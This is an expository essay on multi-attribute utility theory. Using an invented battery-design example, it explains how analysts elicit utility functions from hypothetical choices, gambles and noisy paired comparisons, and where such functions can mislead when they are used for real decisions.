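# Eliciting utility functions over conflicting objectives from hypothetical choices, and using them for real decisions

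## Conflicting objectives, utility functions and hypothetical choices

Multi-objective decision analysis deals with choices where doing better on one aim means doing worse on another. An analyst asks a person to choose among hypothetical cases and uses the answers to work out a numerical function that scores any outcome. The person or a computer program then uses that function to make real decisions. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveyed early uses, including siting airports and power plants, medical treatment and personal investment. Engineers now build such functions into software that searches for designs automatically.

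Take an invented case. A company must choose one battery design for a product that it will sell for years. It wants the battery to last and it wants the battery to be cheap. Among the designs that its engineers could build, lifetime runs from 5 years at worst to 15 at best, and unit cost from $200 at worst to $100 at best. Long-lived designs need dearer materials, so no design is best on both. Four candidates are enough to show the difficulty:

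| Design | Lifetime | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | $100 |
| B | 10 years | $140 |
| C | 15 years | $200 |
| D | 9 years | $150 |

An attribute is a measurable quantity, such as lifetime in years or cost in dollars, that stands for one objective. The objective itself is usually vaguer, for example that customers should not be left with a dead device. The analyst has to choose the list of attributes. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, ask that the list be relevant, inclusive, free of overlap and usable in practice, and add that more than one list will normally meet these demands.

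### Why the Pareto set does not settle the choice

Design B lasts a year longer than D and costs $10 less, so nobody who wants long life and low cost has a reason to pick D. B dominates D, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and strictly better on at least one. The feasible designs that no other feasible design dominates form the Pareto set. Here they are A, B and C, and switching from one of these to another means accepting either a shorter life or a higher cost.

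Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, stress that dominance leaves the remaining designs unranked, and that choosing one requires information about somebody's preferences. Going from A to B adds five years for $40, or $8 a year. Going from B to C adds another five for $60, or $12 a year. If the company values every extra year equally, it should choose A if a year is worth less than $8 to it, B if a year is worth between $8 and $12, and C if a year is worth more. The company can't find out what a year is worth to it by testing batteries.

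Some procedures imply a rate of exchange without stating it. The company could demand at least ten years and take the cheapest design that qualifies, which is B. It would then in effect have decided that the first five extra years are worth $40 and the next five are not worth $60. Or it could imagine an ideal battery, 15 years for $100, and take the real design closest to it. Bell and colleagues, who describe procedures of both sorts, point out that "closest" has no meaning until someone decides how to measure the distance, which means deciding how many dollars of extra cost are as bad as one missing year.

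The filter also requires a fixed direction for each attribute, either more is better or less is better. Özer and Wolfert give staffing levels and operating temperatures as cases where people often want a value in the middle, and there the filter may remove the option they would have liked best. This problem doesn't arise with longer life or lower cost.

### Value functions and utility functions

A value function expresses a person's trade-offs as numbers. It assigns a number to each outcome that involves no uncertainty, and the person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Only the order of the numbers matters, so any increasing transformation of them leaves the ranking unchanged, as Smith and Dyer (2021) note in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*.

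Battery lifetimes are uncertain, though. Suppose that cost is fixed, an old cell chemistry reliably lasts 10 years, and a new one has an even chance of lasting 5 or 15. One value function gives 5, 10 and 15 years the scores 0, 50 and 100, and another gives them 0, 80 and 100. Both rank the three lifetimes identically, so they are equally good as value functions. But the new chemistry has an average score of 50 under either function, while the old one ties with it under the first, scoring 50, and easily beats it under the second, scoring 80.

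Choosing between the chemistries therefore requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Keeney gives it two defining properties: preferred outcomes get higher numbers, and when the outcome depends on chance, the most preferred option is the one with the highest expected utility (the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities). The second property follows from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a set of conditions on consistent choice among gambles. A utility function can also serve as a value function, but the reverse is not generally true.

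Terminology varies. Economists call a value function an "ordinal utility function", and Özer and Wolfert treat value and utility as synonyms. The distinction still matters because an analyst who fits a function to choices among guaranteed outcomes, and then averages it over uncertain outcomes, has assumed something about the person's attitude to risk that cannot be inferred from those choices.

An intermediate kind of scale measures how strongly a person prefers one certain outcome to another. Smith and Dyer illustrate it with a doctor who is weighing job offers in five cities and scores San Francisco at 100, Boston at 60, Los Angeles at 40, Chicago at 15 and Ann Arbor at 0. The differences between scores are meant to show how much better one city is for her than another, so moving from Boston to San Francisco (40 points) is a bigger improvement than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points).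 Critics object that such judgements correspond to no choice, real or imagined, that she could make. Smith and Dyer cite the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone put such a question to him he would ask what it meant. This objection is one reason much of the field prefers to ask people what they would choose.

Risk means that the probabilities are known, and uncertainty means that they are not, though Keeney and Bell and colleagues use "uncertainty" for both. A company with failure records for a hundred thousand cells faces something close to risk. If its new chemistry has spent only eight months on a test bench, it faces uncertainty about how the cells will perform in year twelve. Calculating expected utility requires probabilities in either case, so under uncertainty the decision maker or an expert has to estimate them by judgement. The calculation is then the same, but it doesn't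 show whether people's preferences also stay the same when the probabilities are guesses.

### Why the choices are usually hypothetical

Decision makers usually cannot state the parameters of their own utility function, or even put a utility on a single set of outcomes, according to *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025), a paper on trade-offs in data privacy. Analysts therefore infer the function from people's choices. The simplest question is a paired comparison, which asks which of two outcomes a person prefers, such as 10 years at $140 or 15 years at $200. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025), on automated design, assumes that people answer such questions more readily than they assign numbers. A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people choose repeatedly among options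 that differ on several attributes. In both cases, the elicited utility is the function that the analyst infers from the answers. The usual formulas for it combine separate scores for each attribute into a total.

Most of these questions are hypothetical choices, in which the chooser picks among described cases and knows that nobody will carry the choice out. In a consequential choice, the chooser or someone else receives the result. Consequential choices would be the obvious ones to study, but they are hard to obtain.

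Often the outcomes do not exist yet. The company has built none of its four batteries, and observing a 15-year lifetime would take 15 years. Bell and colleagues describe a project on the spruce budworm, a forest pest in New Brunswick, Canada, whose analysts had to weigh the recreational value of the forest, local employment and lumber company profits. The analysts used simulation models to estimate the effects of each control policy over time, because they could not try every policy on the same forest and compare the results. Even when outcomes can be produced, doing so may cost more than the decision is worth. It would make no sense to manufacture a batch of every candidate battery just to learn from fifty real choices how a product manager trades dollars against years.

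In other cases it would be wrong to impose the outcomes. Keeney recounts a study by Yntema and Klem in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landing conditions. The conditions varied in cloud ceiling (100 to 5,000 feet), visibility (a quarter of a mile to five miles) and fuel remaining at touchdown (15 to 250 gallons). Each pilot chose the preferable landing in each of forty pairs. Making a pilot land with a 100-foot ceiling and 15 gallons of fuel, just to learn his preferences, would endanger him. Environmental economists have a related problem because clean air and wetlands are not sold in markets where they could observe people's choices. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes their method of contingent valuation, which asks people to imagine such a market and say what they would pay.

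One advantage of hypothetical questions is that the analyst can choose them and keep them simple. Bell and colleagues say that the questions should involve much simpler trade-offs than the real problem does. A manager who could not reliably rank twenty complete product plans may have no trouble choosing between two batteries that differ in two respects. But the answers must then hold for the complicated decision too. This depends on transfer, which is how well an elicited utility predicts or guides decisions other than those it was fitted to.

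### Three steps at which error can enter

Keeney divided decision analysis into structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences and evaluating the alternatives. He thought quantifying preferences was the weakest step when there were several objectives. This weakness has more than one source, which we can see by following the battery decision from the manager's thinking to the factory.

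A person's answers may not reflect their aims. The manager may picture the price vividly but barely consider warranty claims in year seven, or may give the answer that sounds responsible because the choice has no real consequences. The manager may also be the wrong person to ask, since customers will use the battery. If the batteries are described only by lifetime and cost, the answers can't show how much the manager cares about weight or fires.

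Even if the answers are perfect, the analyst has only a few dozen of them and needs a function that covers every possible battery. The analyst gets one by assuming a general shape and adjusting it to fit the answers, but the shape may be wrong. *One Step Preference Elicitation in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2021) includes a deliberate mismatch of this kind. The simulated person's true utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, while the algorithm fits a Chebyshev function, in which the score depends on whichever objective is doing worst after weighting. A person whose utility is a weighted sum will accept a very short lifetime if the battery is cheap enough, and the fitted function may not allow for that.

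The remaining step is to use the fitted function to make a decision. Once the company relies on the elicited utility in place of what it would want if fully informed, the function has become a proxy utility. (The term also covers functions that a program has learned from other data.) The company may apply the proxy to a new product, to different customers or to a 25-year battery, though the questions only went up to 15 years. It may also use the proxy in an automated search, where a program generates thousands of designs and keeps whatever scores highest, instead of using it to rank a few designs that engineers have drawn up and reviewed.

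Suppose every battery in the survey had a fire-resistant casing, which nobody mentioned because they took it for granted. The fitted function could match the manager's preferences exactly for all such batteries. But a search program that tried removing the casing would find a design with the same lifetime and a lower cost, and would rank it above the safe one. Over-optimisation is search that keeps raising the proxy utility while true utility stalls or falls. A person choosing from a shortlist can run into the same flaw in the function only if the list already includes a battery without the casing.

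### Whether there is a true utility to measure

"True utility" is a disputed notion. Slovic takes from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two disagree about accuracy, but both think a pitch is a ball or a strike before they call it. The corresponding view of preferences is that people have values before anyone asks about them, and that a question measures those values well or badly. Standard theories of rational choice need something like this view, because they assume that two equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ranking.

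The last umpire stands for the view that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the wording of the question affects the result. Slovic favours this view, chiefly because of laboratory experiments in which equivalent questions produced different rankings. It is most plausible for complex and unfamiliar things. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to derive specific preferences from more basic values. This fairly moderate position seems to fit the battery case well. The manager surely has a settled wish for profit and dislike of angry customers, but is much less likely to have had a price in mind for the eleventh year of battery life before being asked.

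The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, went further and suggested that there may be nothing for people to maximise, because they have many goals with no common measure and act as problem solvers instead. If so, even a perfect questionnaire would not find a true utility function.

The dispute affects both what an analyst should try to do and how to interpret a failure. If the preferences already exist, a good question disturbs them as little as possible. If the question helps to create them, Slovic and his co-authors Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein want the analyst to act less like an archaeologist and more like an architect, helping the person build a judgement they can defend. Suppose the manager's answers favour design C, but the manager then signs the order for B. On the measurement view, at least one of these choices fails to reflect what the manager wants. On the constructive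 view, both may be sincere, and the company has to decide which occasion was better for making up its mind.

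## Theory: what a person's answers can reveal about trade-offs

Even if the battery manager has settled preferences and reports them accurately, turning her answers into a score for every possible battery requires assumptions about how her preferences relate to one another. Multiattribute utility theory consists mostly of such assumptions and proofs of which scoring formula each one permits.

### The axioms and the scale they allow

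Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences among gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, and a guaranteed outcome is a gamble in which that outcome has a probability of 1. Peter Fishburn states the axioms as three conditions in his chapter of the volume edited by Bell and colleagues.

The first condition is that the person can rank all gambles, allowing ties, without contradiction. If the manager prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she must not prefer Z to X. The second, which economists call independence, is that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles never reverses her preference between them. If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same holds for any other odds that leave some chance of X or Y. The third is continuity. If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers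 some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. A manager who would refuse any cost saving that brought a chance of a fatal fire, however tiny the chance, would violate continuity.

Anyone whose preferences meet these conditions has a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles as she does. The function is unique except for its scale and origin, so the analyst can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but any other change will misrank some gamble. The analyst can therefore set the worst battery at 0 and the best at 1. Because that zero is arbitrary, a score of 0.6 doesn't mean "60% as good". Differences in utility can still be compared, which a value function doesn't allow. If going from 5 to 8 years raises utility as much as going from 8 to 15, this holds on every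 permitted scale.

These axioms apply when the probabilities are given. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) also describes Leonard Savage's theory, which covers cases without stated odds. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five eggs into a dish and must decide whether to break a sixth, which may be rotten, into the same dish. If the cook's preferences among such acts satisfy Savage's axioms, we can derive from those preferences both a utility for each result and the cook's own probability that the egg is bad. The cook then ranks acts by expected utility, just as with known odds.

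### Independence conditions and the forms they justify

The axioms imply that a utility function over batteries exists, but not what it looks like. Eleven lifetimes in whole years and eleven prices in $10 steps make 121 possible batteries, and three more attributes with eleven levels each would bring the total to 161,051. Two batteries are also harder to compare the more attributes they differ on.

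Howard Raiffa suggested a way around this in a discussion printed in the Bell volume. If two options differ on four attributes, the analyst can invent a third that matches one of them on two attributes and the other on the remaining two. Each comparison with the invented option then involves only two differences. If the person ranks the invented option between the two originals, the ordering axiom implies which original they prefer. This helps with a single pair, but to score every battery, the analyst needs to build the utility function from simpler functions, one for each attribute.

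The standard account of when this works is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. Its two main conditions are preferential independence and utility independence, both of which Keeney defines in his survey. A pair of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the person's trade-offs between the two don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if cost and lifetime are preferentially independent of weight, and the manager would pay $8 for an extra year of life in a light battery, she would also pay $8 for it in a heavy one. Lifetime is utility independent of cost if her preferences among gambles on lifetime, with cost held fixed, don't depend on what that cost is. Keeney introduced utility independence in 1971, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*.

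In Fishburn's obvious example of independence failing, a diner prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so the diner's preference about wine depends on the main course. Other failures are harder to see. The manager may want longer life at every price, yet take risks with the lifetime of a cheap battery that she wouldn't take with an expensive one. To check, the analyst sets the cost at $200 and finds the guaranteed lifetime that the manager likes as much as an even chance of 5 or 15 years. Suppose it is 8 years. The analyst then asks again with the cost at $100. If the manager now says 9 years, utility independence has failed.

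Keeney tried this approach with the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. The attributes were the percentage of requested blood that the hospital could not supply and the percentage that expired. He verified utility independence, applied the theorem for two attributes, and thought the resulting function represented her preferences reasonably well.

If each of two attributes is utility independent of the other, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. To see why, let u₁ be the utility of the battery's lifetime, from 0 at 5 years to 1 at 15 years, and let u₂ be the utility of its cost, from 0 at $200 to 1 at $100. Let U be the utility of the whole battery, from 0 for 5 years at $200 to 1 for 15 years at $100. Let k₁ be the value of U for 15 years at $200, and k₂ its value for 5 years at $100.

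Since the manager ranks gambles on lifetime identically at every cost, U at one cost can differ from U at another only in scale and origin. At any fixed cost, then, U is a straight-line function of u₁. By the same reasoning, at any fixed lifetime it is a straight-line function of u₂. For 5-year batteries U rises from 0 to k₂ as the cost improves, so it equals k₂u₂. For 15-year batteries it rises from k₁ to 1, so it equals k₁ + (1 − k₁)u₂. Any other lifetime lies a fraction u₁ of the way between these two lines, which gives

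U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term disappears and U is additive, a weighted sum. Otherwise it is convenient to define a constant K by Kk₁k₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂. The formula then rearranges into the multiplicative form, which for n attributes is

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

U must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best, so the analyst finds K by solving 1 + K = (1 + Kk₁)(1 + Kk₂) … (1 + Kkₙ). Keeney's rule is that K is positive when the constants k add up to less than 1, and lies between −1 and 0 when they add up to more than 1. When the other attributes are already good, an improvement in one attribute is worth more if K is positive and less if K is negative, as when either of two safety devices would be enough on its own.

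A utility function over three or more attributes is additive or multiplicative if one attribute is utility independent of all the rest and each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the remaining attributes. Keeney's 1974 paper, *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, emphasises that there are only as many conditions as attributes, and that each involves either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. A person can therefore consider each condition and say whether it holds.

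If each attribute is utility independent on its own but groups of attributes are not, a more flexible formula still applies. Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, give it as a sum with a separate constant for every combination of attributes. With ten attributes, this formula needs 1,023 constants, while the multiplicative form needs ten. Keeney thought that the additive and multiplicative forms were the practical ones for about four or more attributes, and that they were often good approximations even when their conditions failed somewhat.

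### Certainty equivalents and standard gambles

With the form settled, the analyst needs a utility curve for each attribute. In a certainty-equivalent question, the analyst keeps a gamble fixed and varies a guaranteed outcome. The manager prefers 14 years for sure to an even chance of 5 or 15 years, but she prefers the gamble to 6 years for sure. The analyst narrows the gap until she is indifferent, at 8 years. Since u₁(5) = 0 and u₁(15) = 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so u₁(8) = 0.5. The gamble averages 10 years, so her indifference at 8 shows that she is risk-averse about lifetime.

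Further questions divide the scale into smaller intervals. Suppose she values an even chance of 5 or 8 years as much as 6 years for sure, and an even chance of 8 or 15 years as much as 11 years for sure. Then u₁(6) = 0.25 and u₁(11) = 0.75. Another question can check the curve. An even chance of 6 or 11 years has an expected utility of 0.5, which is also the utility of 8 years, so she should value that gamble at 8 years if the curve is right.

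The probability-equivalent question, or standard gamble, keeps the outcomes fixed and varies the odds. The analyst asks her what chance of 15 years, with 5 years otherwise, would make the gamble as good as 8 years for sure. Her answer is the utility of 8 years, and it must be 0.5 to agree with her earlier answer. This version suits attributes with separate categories, such as three types of casing, because only the probability needs to vary continuously.

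Both questions require a precise point of indifference, and Fishburn doubts that people have one. The manager might be undecided at every probability from 0.45 to 0.6. Fishburn also warns that the estimated curve may depend on which two outcomes the analyst picks as the fixed ends of the gamble.

### Setting the constants and scoring the batteries

The constants k₁ and k₂ also come from standard gambles, this time on whole batteries. To find k₁, the analyst asks the manager to compare a certain battery with the longest life and the worst cost, 15 years at $200, with a gamble. The gamble gives the best of both, 15 years at $100, with probability p, and otherwise the worst of both, 5 years at $200. The p that makes her indifferent is k₁, because the certain battery has utility k₁ and the gamble has expected utility p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The same question about a 5-year battery at $100 gives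 k₂. Suppose she answers 0.6 for k₁ and 0.3 for k₂.

The constants add up to 0.9, so the product term gets the missing 0.1:

U = 0.6u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.1u₁u₂.

In the multiplicative form, K is 0.1 divided by 0.18, or about 0.56. The manager values long life and low cost slightly more together than separately, so increasing a battery's life from 5 to 15 years adds 0.6 to the utility of a $200 battery and 0.7 to that of a $100 battery.

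An analyst who assumed the additive form might rescale 0.6 and 0.3 to 2/3 and 1/3 so that they sum to 1. This would keep their ratio but remove the interaction. The table compares the two functions on the company's four designs and a hypothetical fifth battery. In both functions, the utility of cost falls linearly from $100 to $200, and the utility of lifetime is interpolated linearly between her answers.

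| Battery | U with the product term | Rescaled additive score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years, $100 (imaginary) | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| A: 5 years, $100 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| B: 10 years, $140 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| C: 15 years, $200 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| D: 9 years, $150 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The manager's own function ranks 8 years at the best cost (0.65) above 15 years at the worst cost (0.60). With the additive weights, the two tie at two thirds. Among the designs the company can build, dropping the product term changes the best choice from B to C. The margins are small, but the change comes entirely from the analyst's assumption about the function's form, since the manager's answers are the same in both cases.

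A choice between guaranteed outcomes is a useful check on the constants. Ha and Haddawy describe asking a person to imagine one attribute raised from its worst level, then to say how far another would have to rise instead to be equally good. For the manager, 8 years at $200 has a utility of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as 5 years at $100. If she clearly prefers one of these batteries, at least one of her answers about gambles needs rechecking.

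The constants k₁ and k₂ depend on the ranges of the attributes, so it is a mistake to read them, as people often do, as the importance of lifetime and of cost. If the longest available life were 8 years instead of 15, the best possible battery would last 8 years and cost $100, which scores 0.65 on the old scale. Dividing by 0.65 to bring that score back to 1 gives constants of 0.46 for both attributes. The constant for lifetime has fallen and the one for cost has risen, though the manager's preferences are the same as before. So asking her directly whether lifetime matters twice as much as cost can't replace these questions unless she has the exact ranges in mind.

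### A choice that tests additivity

The additive form requires value independence, Fishburn's term for a condition stronger than utility independence. Under value independence, a person's ranking of gambles depends only on the chances of each level of each attribute taken separately, not on which levels occur together. Fishburn shows that 50-50 gambles are enough to test for it.

For the battery, the analyst offers the manager two gambles. The first gives an even chance of 15 years at $100 or 5 years at $200, and the second gives an even chance of 15 years at $200 or 5 years at $100. Both give a 50% chance of each lifetime and each cost, but only the first pairs the longer lifetime with the lower cost. If the manager's utility function is additive, she must be indifferent between them. With the function above, the first gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, and the second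 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so she should choose the first.

Other people have the opposite preference, as in Fishburn's example of income over two periods. One gamble pays either $10,000 in both periods or $20,000 in both. The other pays $10,000 in one period and $20,000 in the other, with only the order uncertain. Some people prefer the second because it guarantees one good period. Fishburn expected value independence to fail often for incomes, and cites an experiment by Delbeke and Fauville in which most subjects violated it. If analysts still use the additive form as an approximation, he suggests setting the scale at levels away from the extremes, because the distortion is likely to be worst at the extremes.

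Additivity is useful in practice because it lets an analyst evaluate uncertain options one attribute at a time. An option with higher expected utility on every attribute is then better overall. Ha and Haddawy show that this can fail with a multiplicative function. In their example, overall utility is the product of two single-attribute utilities. One plan has an even chance of scoring 1 on the first attribute and 0 on the second, or the reverse. The other has a quarter chance of each of these results and a half chance of scoring 1/3 on both attributes. The first plan has the higher expected utility on each attribute, 1/2 against 5/12. But it always scores 0 on one of them, so its overall expected utility is 0, while the second plan's is 1/18. Comparing plans one attribute at a time does work with a multiplicative function if the attributes vary independently of each other, but battery life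 and cost may well not.

### Equal steps of utility without known probabilities

In a certainty-equivalent question, the analyst writes u₁(8) = 0.5 because the stated chance is one half. If the manager in effect gives the better outcome a weight of only 0.4, as people who distort probabilities might, the correct figure is 0.4. If the odds are unknown, the analyst has no figure to use. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe (1996) propose a trade-off method that avoids both problems by comparing pairs of gambles.

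Suppose the life of two new cell chemistries depends on whether summers in the main market are mild or hot, and nobody knows how likely either is. In hot summers, chemistry P lasts 3 years and chemistry Q lasts 4. In mild summers, Q lasts 5 years. The analyst asks the manager how long P would have to last in mild summers for her to be indifferent between P and Q, and she says 6 years. The analyst then raises Q's life in mild summers from 5 years to 6, keeps the hot-summer figures the same, and repeats the question. This time she says 8 years. Two more rounds give 11 and 15 years.

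Let p be whatever probability she assigns to mild summers. Since she is indifferent in the first round, the two expected utilities are equal:

p·u(6) + (1 − p)·u(3) = p·u(5) + (1 − p)·u(4).

Moving the terms around gives

p[u(6) − u(5)] = (1 − p)[u(4) − u(3)].

The second round gives the same equation with the next pair of lifetimes:

p[u(8) − u(6)] = (1 − p)[u(4) − u(3)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides must be equal too. Both contain p, and as long as p is not zero it cancels:

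u(8) − u(6) = u(6) − u(5).

The later rounds extend the chain, so the steps from 5 to 6, 6 to 8, 8 to 11 and 11 to 15 years are all equal in utility. Setting u(5) = 0 and u(15) = 1 gives u(6) = 0.25, u(8) = 0.5 and u(11) = 0.75, which agrees with her certainty equivalents. The analyst doesn't need to know the value of p, as long as it stays the same from one round to the next.

The algebra also works if she distorts probabilities, because any two fixed positive weights used in place of p and 1 − p cancel in the same way. In some theories, an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or the worse one in the gamble. Wakker and Deneffe therefore advise keeping the reference outcomes (here 3 and 4 years) entirely below or entirely above the range of interest, so that the order of the outcomes never switches.

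The method also bears on Machina's complaint that he would not know what a question about strength of preference meant. The manager has only said when two gambles were equally good. Those answers determine whether the step from 11 to 15 years is as big an improvement as the step from 5 to 6, so she has never had to compare the steps herself.

The drawbacks are mostly practical. Each question involves two gambles instead of one, and the method needs one more question than the others to obtain the same number of utilities. Each answer also goes into the next question, so errors accumulate. Wakker and Deneffe estimate that the ninth value would have about three times the error of the first if individual errors were independent and equally large. The analyst can choose where the chain starts but not where it ends, so it might have stopped at 13 years or overshot to 17. In their experiment on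 years of life, they excluded four people from the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question. It is also easy to answer lazily by adding the same number of years each time. Sixteen of their 81 subjects gave equal steps, though some may have meant it.

They recommend cross-checks against these errors. The analyst can rerun the chain with different hot-summer lifetimes and should get the same steps. If not, the manager has made a mistake or is not maximising expected utility.

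### What the answers leave open

The fitted U describes the manager's preferences only for batteries with the weight and safety she assumed while answering. Her trade-off might be different for a heavy battery. This is a question of preferential independence, and the analyst can't test it without mentioning weight. Bell and colleagues warn that leaving out intangible attributes may seriously distort an analysis.

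The answers also give no information about levels outside the ranges. The manager's equal steps were 1, 2, 3 and 4 years long. If the pattern continued, the next step would be 5 years and a 20-year battery would have a lifetime utility of 1.25. But if customers throw the product away after 15 years, extra life is worthless and the battery's lifetime utility is 1. Her answers fit both curves. Even inside the ranges, some questions use batteries that nobody can make. The gambles that set k₁ and k₂ offer a 15-year battery at $100 as a prize, and the company's engineers have no such design. Fishburn explicitly assumes that people can evaluate every combination of levels, including combinations that match no real outcome.

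Asking about more attributes or wider ranges does not reveal attitude to risk if every question concerns guaranteed batteries. The manager's own function shows why. With her constants, the multiplicative form is

1 + KU = (1 + u₁/3)(1 + u₂/6).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales note in general terms:

V = log(1 + u₁/3) + log(1 + u₂/6).

V rises whenever U rises, so both functions rank guaranteed batteries in the same order, and no number of choices between such batteries can distinguish them. They can rank gambles differently. Because V is additive, an analyst who averaged it would call the two gambles in the additivity test equally good, while the manager prefers one of them. Asking her to rate batteries from 0 to 100 doesn't help either. Wakker and Deneffe see no reason why such ratings should be the right numbers to average, even for someone who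 follows expected utility exactly.

A user's aversion to risk can change which design is recommended. Thurston and Tian (2013), in *A Method for Integrating Utility Analysis into an Expert System*, built software for choosing car bumper materials that calculates K from users' answers to lottery questions and ranks the feasible designs by expected utility. Given the profile of a typical, risk-averse truck designer, it picked a plain stamped steel bumper, as an older rule-based version had done. For a user much less averse to risk, it kept the steel beam but added a plastic cover and a foam energy absorber. That design had a utility of 0.80 for this user, compared with 0.64 for the plain bumper. The older version's rules assumed a fixed attitude to uncertain manufacturing costs and gave every user the same answer.

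### Whether the axioms have to describe real people

All of this assumes that the manager obeys the axioms, and there is plenty of evidence that people don't. In his chapter of the Bell volume, Amos Tversky describes graduate students and academics who violated the independence axiom and mostly declined to change their choices when he gave them the chance. If expected utility theory doesn't describe how people choose, it may seem odd to use it to measure their preferences.

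Decision analysts usually reply that they are giving advice. Wakker and Deneffe accept that expected utility does not adequately describe how people choose, but still take it as the right standard for choosing well under uncertainty. In 1996 they saw no rival theory ready for practical use in advice. Maurice Allais and others rejected expected utility as a standard too, so the reply does not settle the argument. If expected utility is the standard, the client should fix inconsistent answers. If the manager values an even chance of 5 or 15 years at 8 years, and later values an even chance of 6 or 11 at 9, the analyst shows her both answers and asks her to think again.

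This seems a fair defence of calculating expected utilities once the utility function is known. It is less convincing as a defence of how the analyst obtains that function, because the person answering the questions may be violating the axioms. Wakker and Deneffe concede that elicitation is a descriptive activity, which is why they wanted a method that works despite some violations.

Tversky adds that decision theory requires coherence but doesn't show how to reach it. The manager could fix her inconsistency by changing the 9 to an 8, which leaves her curve unchanged. Design B then wins, 0.62 to 0.60. Or she could decide that 9 years was right for both gambles. If she still gives 6 and 11 when the analyst repeats the other questions with 9 in place of 8, the utility of a 10-year life falls from 0.67 to about 0.63. B's score drops to 0.59, and C wins. Both fixes satisfy the axioms, so she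 has to choose between them on other grounds.

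## Algorithms that learn a utility function from paired comparisons

When the manager contradicted herself about 8 and 9 years, the analyst had to ask her to think again. Machine-learning researchers usually expect some answers to be wrong, so instead of fitting one utility function, they keep a range of candidates and update the probability of each as answers come in. They also drop the gamble questions, which ask for precise points of indifference, and use only paired comparisons. A comparison gives much less information than a point of indifference, so the choice of questions matters a lot, and a program picks each one based on the answers so far.

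### Turning a noisy answer into data

Suppose the manager judges each battery with a small random error. Her true utility for battery A is g(A), but on the day she perceives g(A) plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation λ, and likewise for B. She picks whichever seems better. The difference between two independent errors of this kind has a standard deviation of √2 λ, so the chance that she picks A is

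P(A over B) = Φ((g(A) − g(B)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This is the probit rule, which Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, use to interpret answers. The manager's utilities for designs B, C and A were 0.62, 0.60 and 0.30. If λ is 0.1, she picks B over C only 56% of the time, but she picks B over A 99% of the time. Most of her mistakes will therefore be between batteries that she values almost equally.

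Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo (2025), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization*, replace Φ with a logistic curve. The choice hardly matters, because the two curves are almost identical once their scales match, as Wang, Branke and Poloczek show by plotting them in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*.

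Multiplying g and λ by the same number changes none of the probabilities, so the answers fix the size of a utility difference only relative to the noise. A difference in g then measures how reliably the manager can tell two batteries apart. In principle, her error rates could distinguish her U from V, its additive counterpart, because the two functions predict different rates. They still wouldn't show which function describes her attitude to gambles, because someone can reliably tell 14 years from 15 and have no particular view about risking one for the other.

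### What two answers imply about a weight

A colleague of the manager shares her curves u₁ for lifetime and u₂ for cost, and his utility function is additive:

U = w u₁ + (1 − w) u₂.

The analyst needs to find w. The first question offers a battery scoring 0.8 on lifetime and 0.3 on cost (about 11.8 years for $170) and another scoring 0.4 and 0.6 (about 7.2 years for $140). He prefers the first. If he made no mistake, then

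0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w),

which simplifies to 0.7w > 0.3, so w is above 0.429. In the second question he prefers (0.6, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.2), or roughly 9.2 years for $130 to 13.4 years for $180. This gives 0.5(1 − w) > 0.3w, so w is below 0.625.

After two answers, the analyst still doesn't know the exact value of w but can already choose design B. Of the company's four designs, B has the highest utility for every w between 0.375 and 0.643, and every value of w still consistent with those answers lies inside that range.

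A question in which one battery dominates the other would have been useless. If he prefers (0.7, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.4), the inequality reduces to 0.2 > 0, which is true whatever w is. (Under the probit rule a pair like this can give a faint hint about w if the two gaps are unequal, because w then affects how often he slips.)

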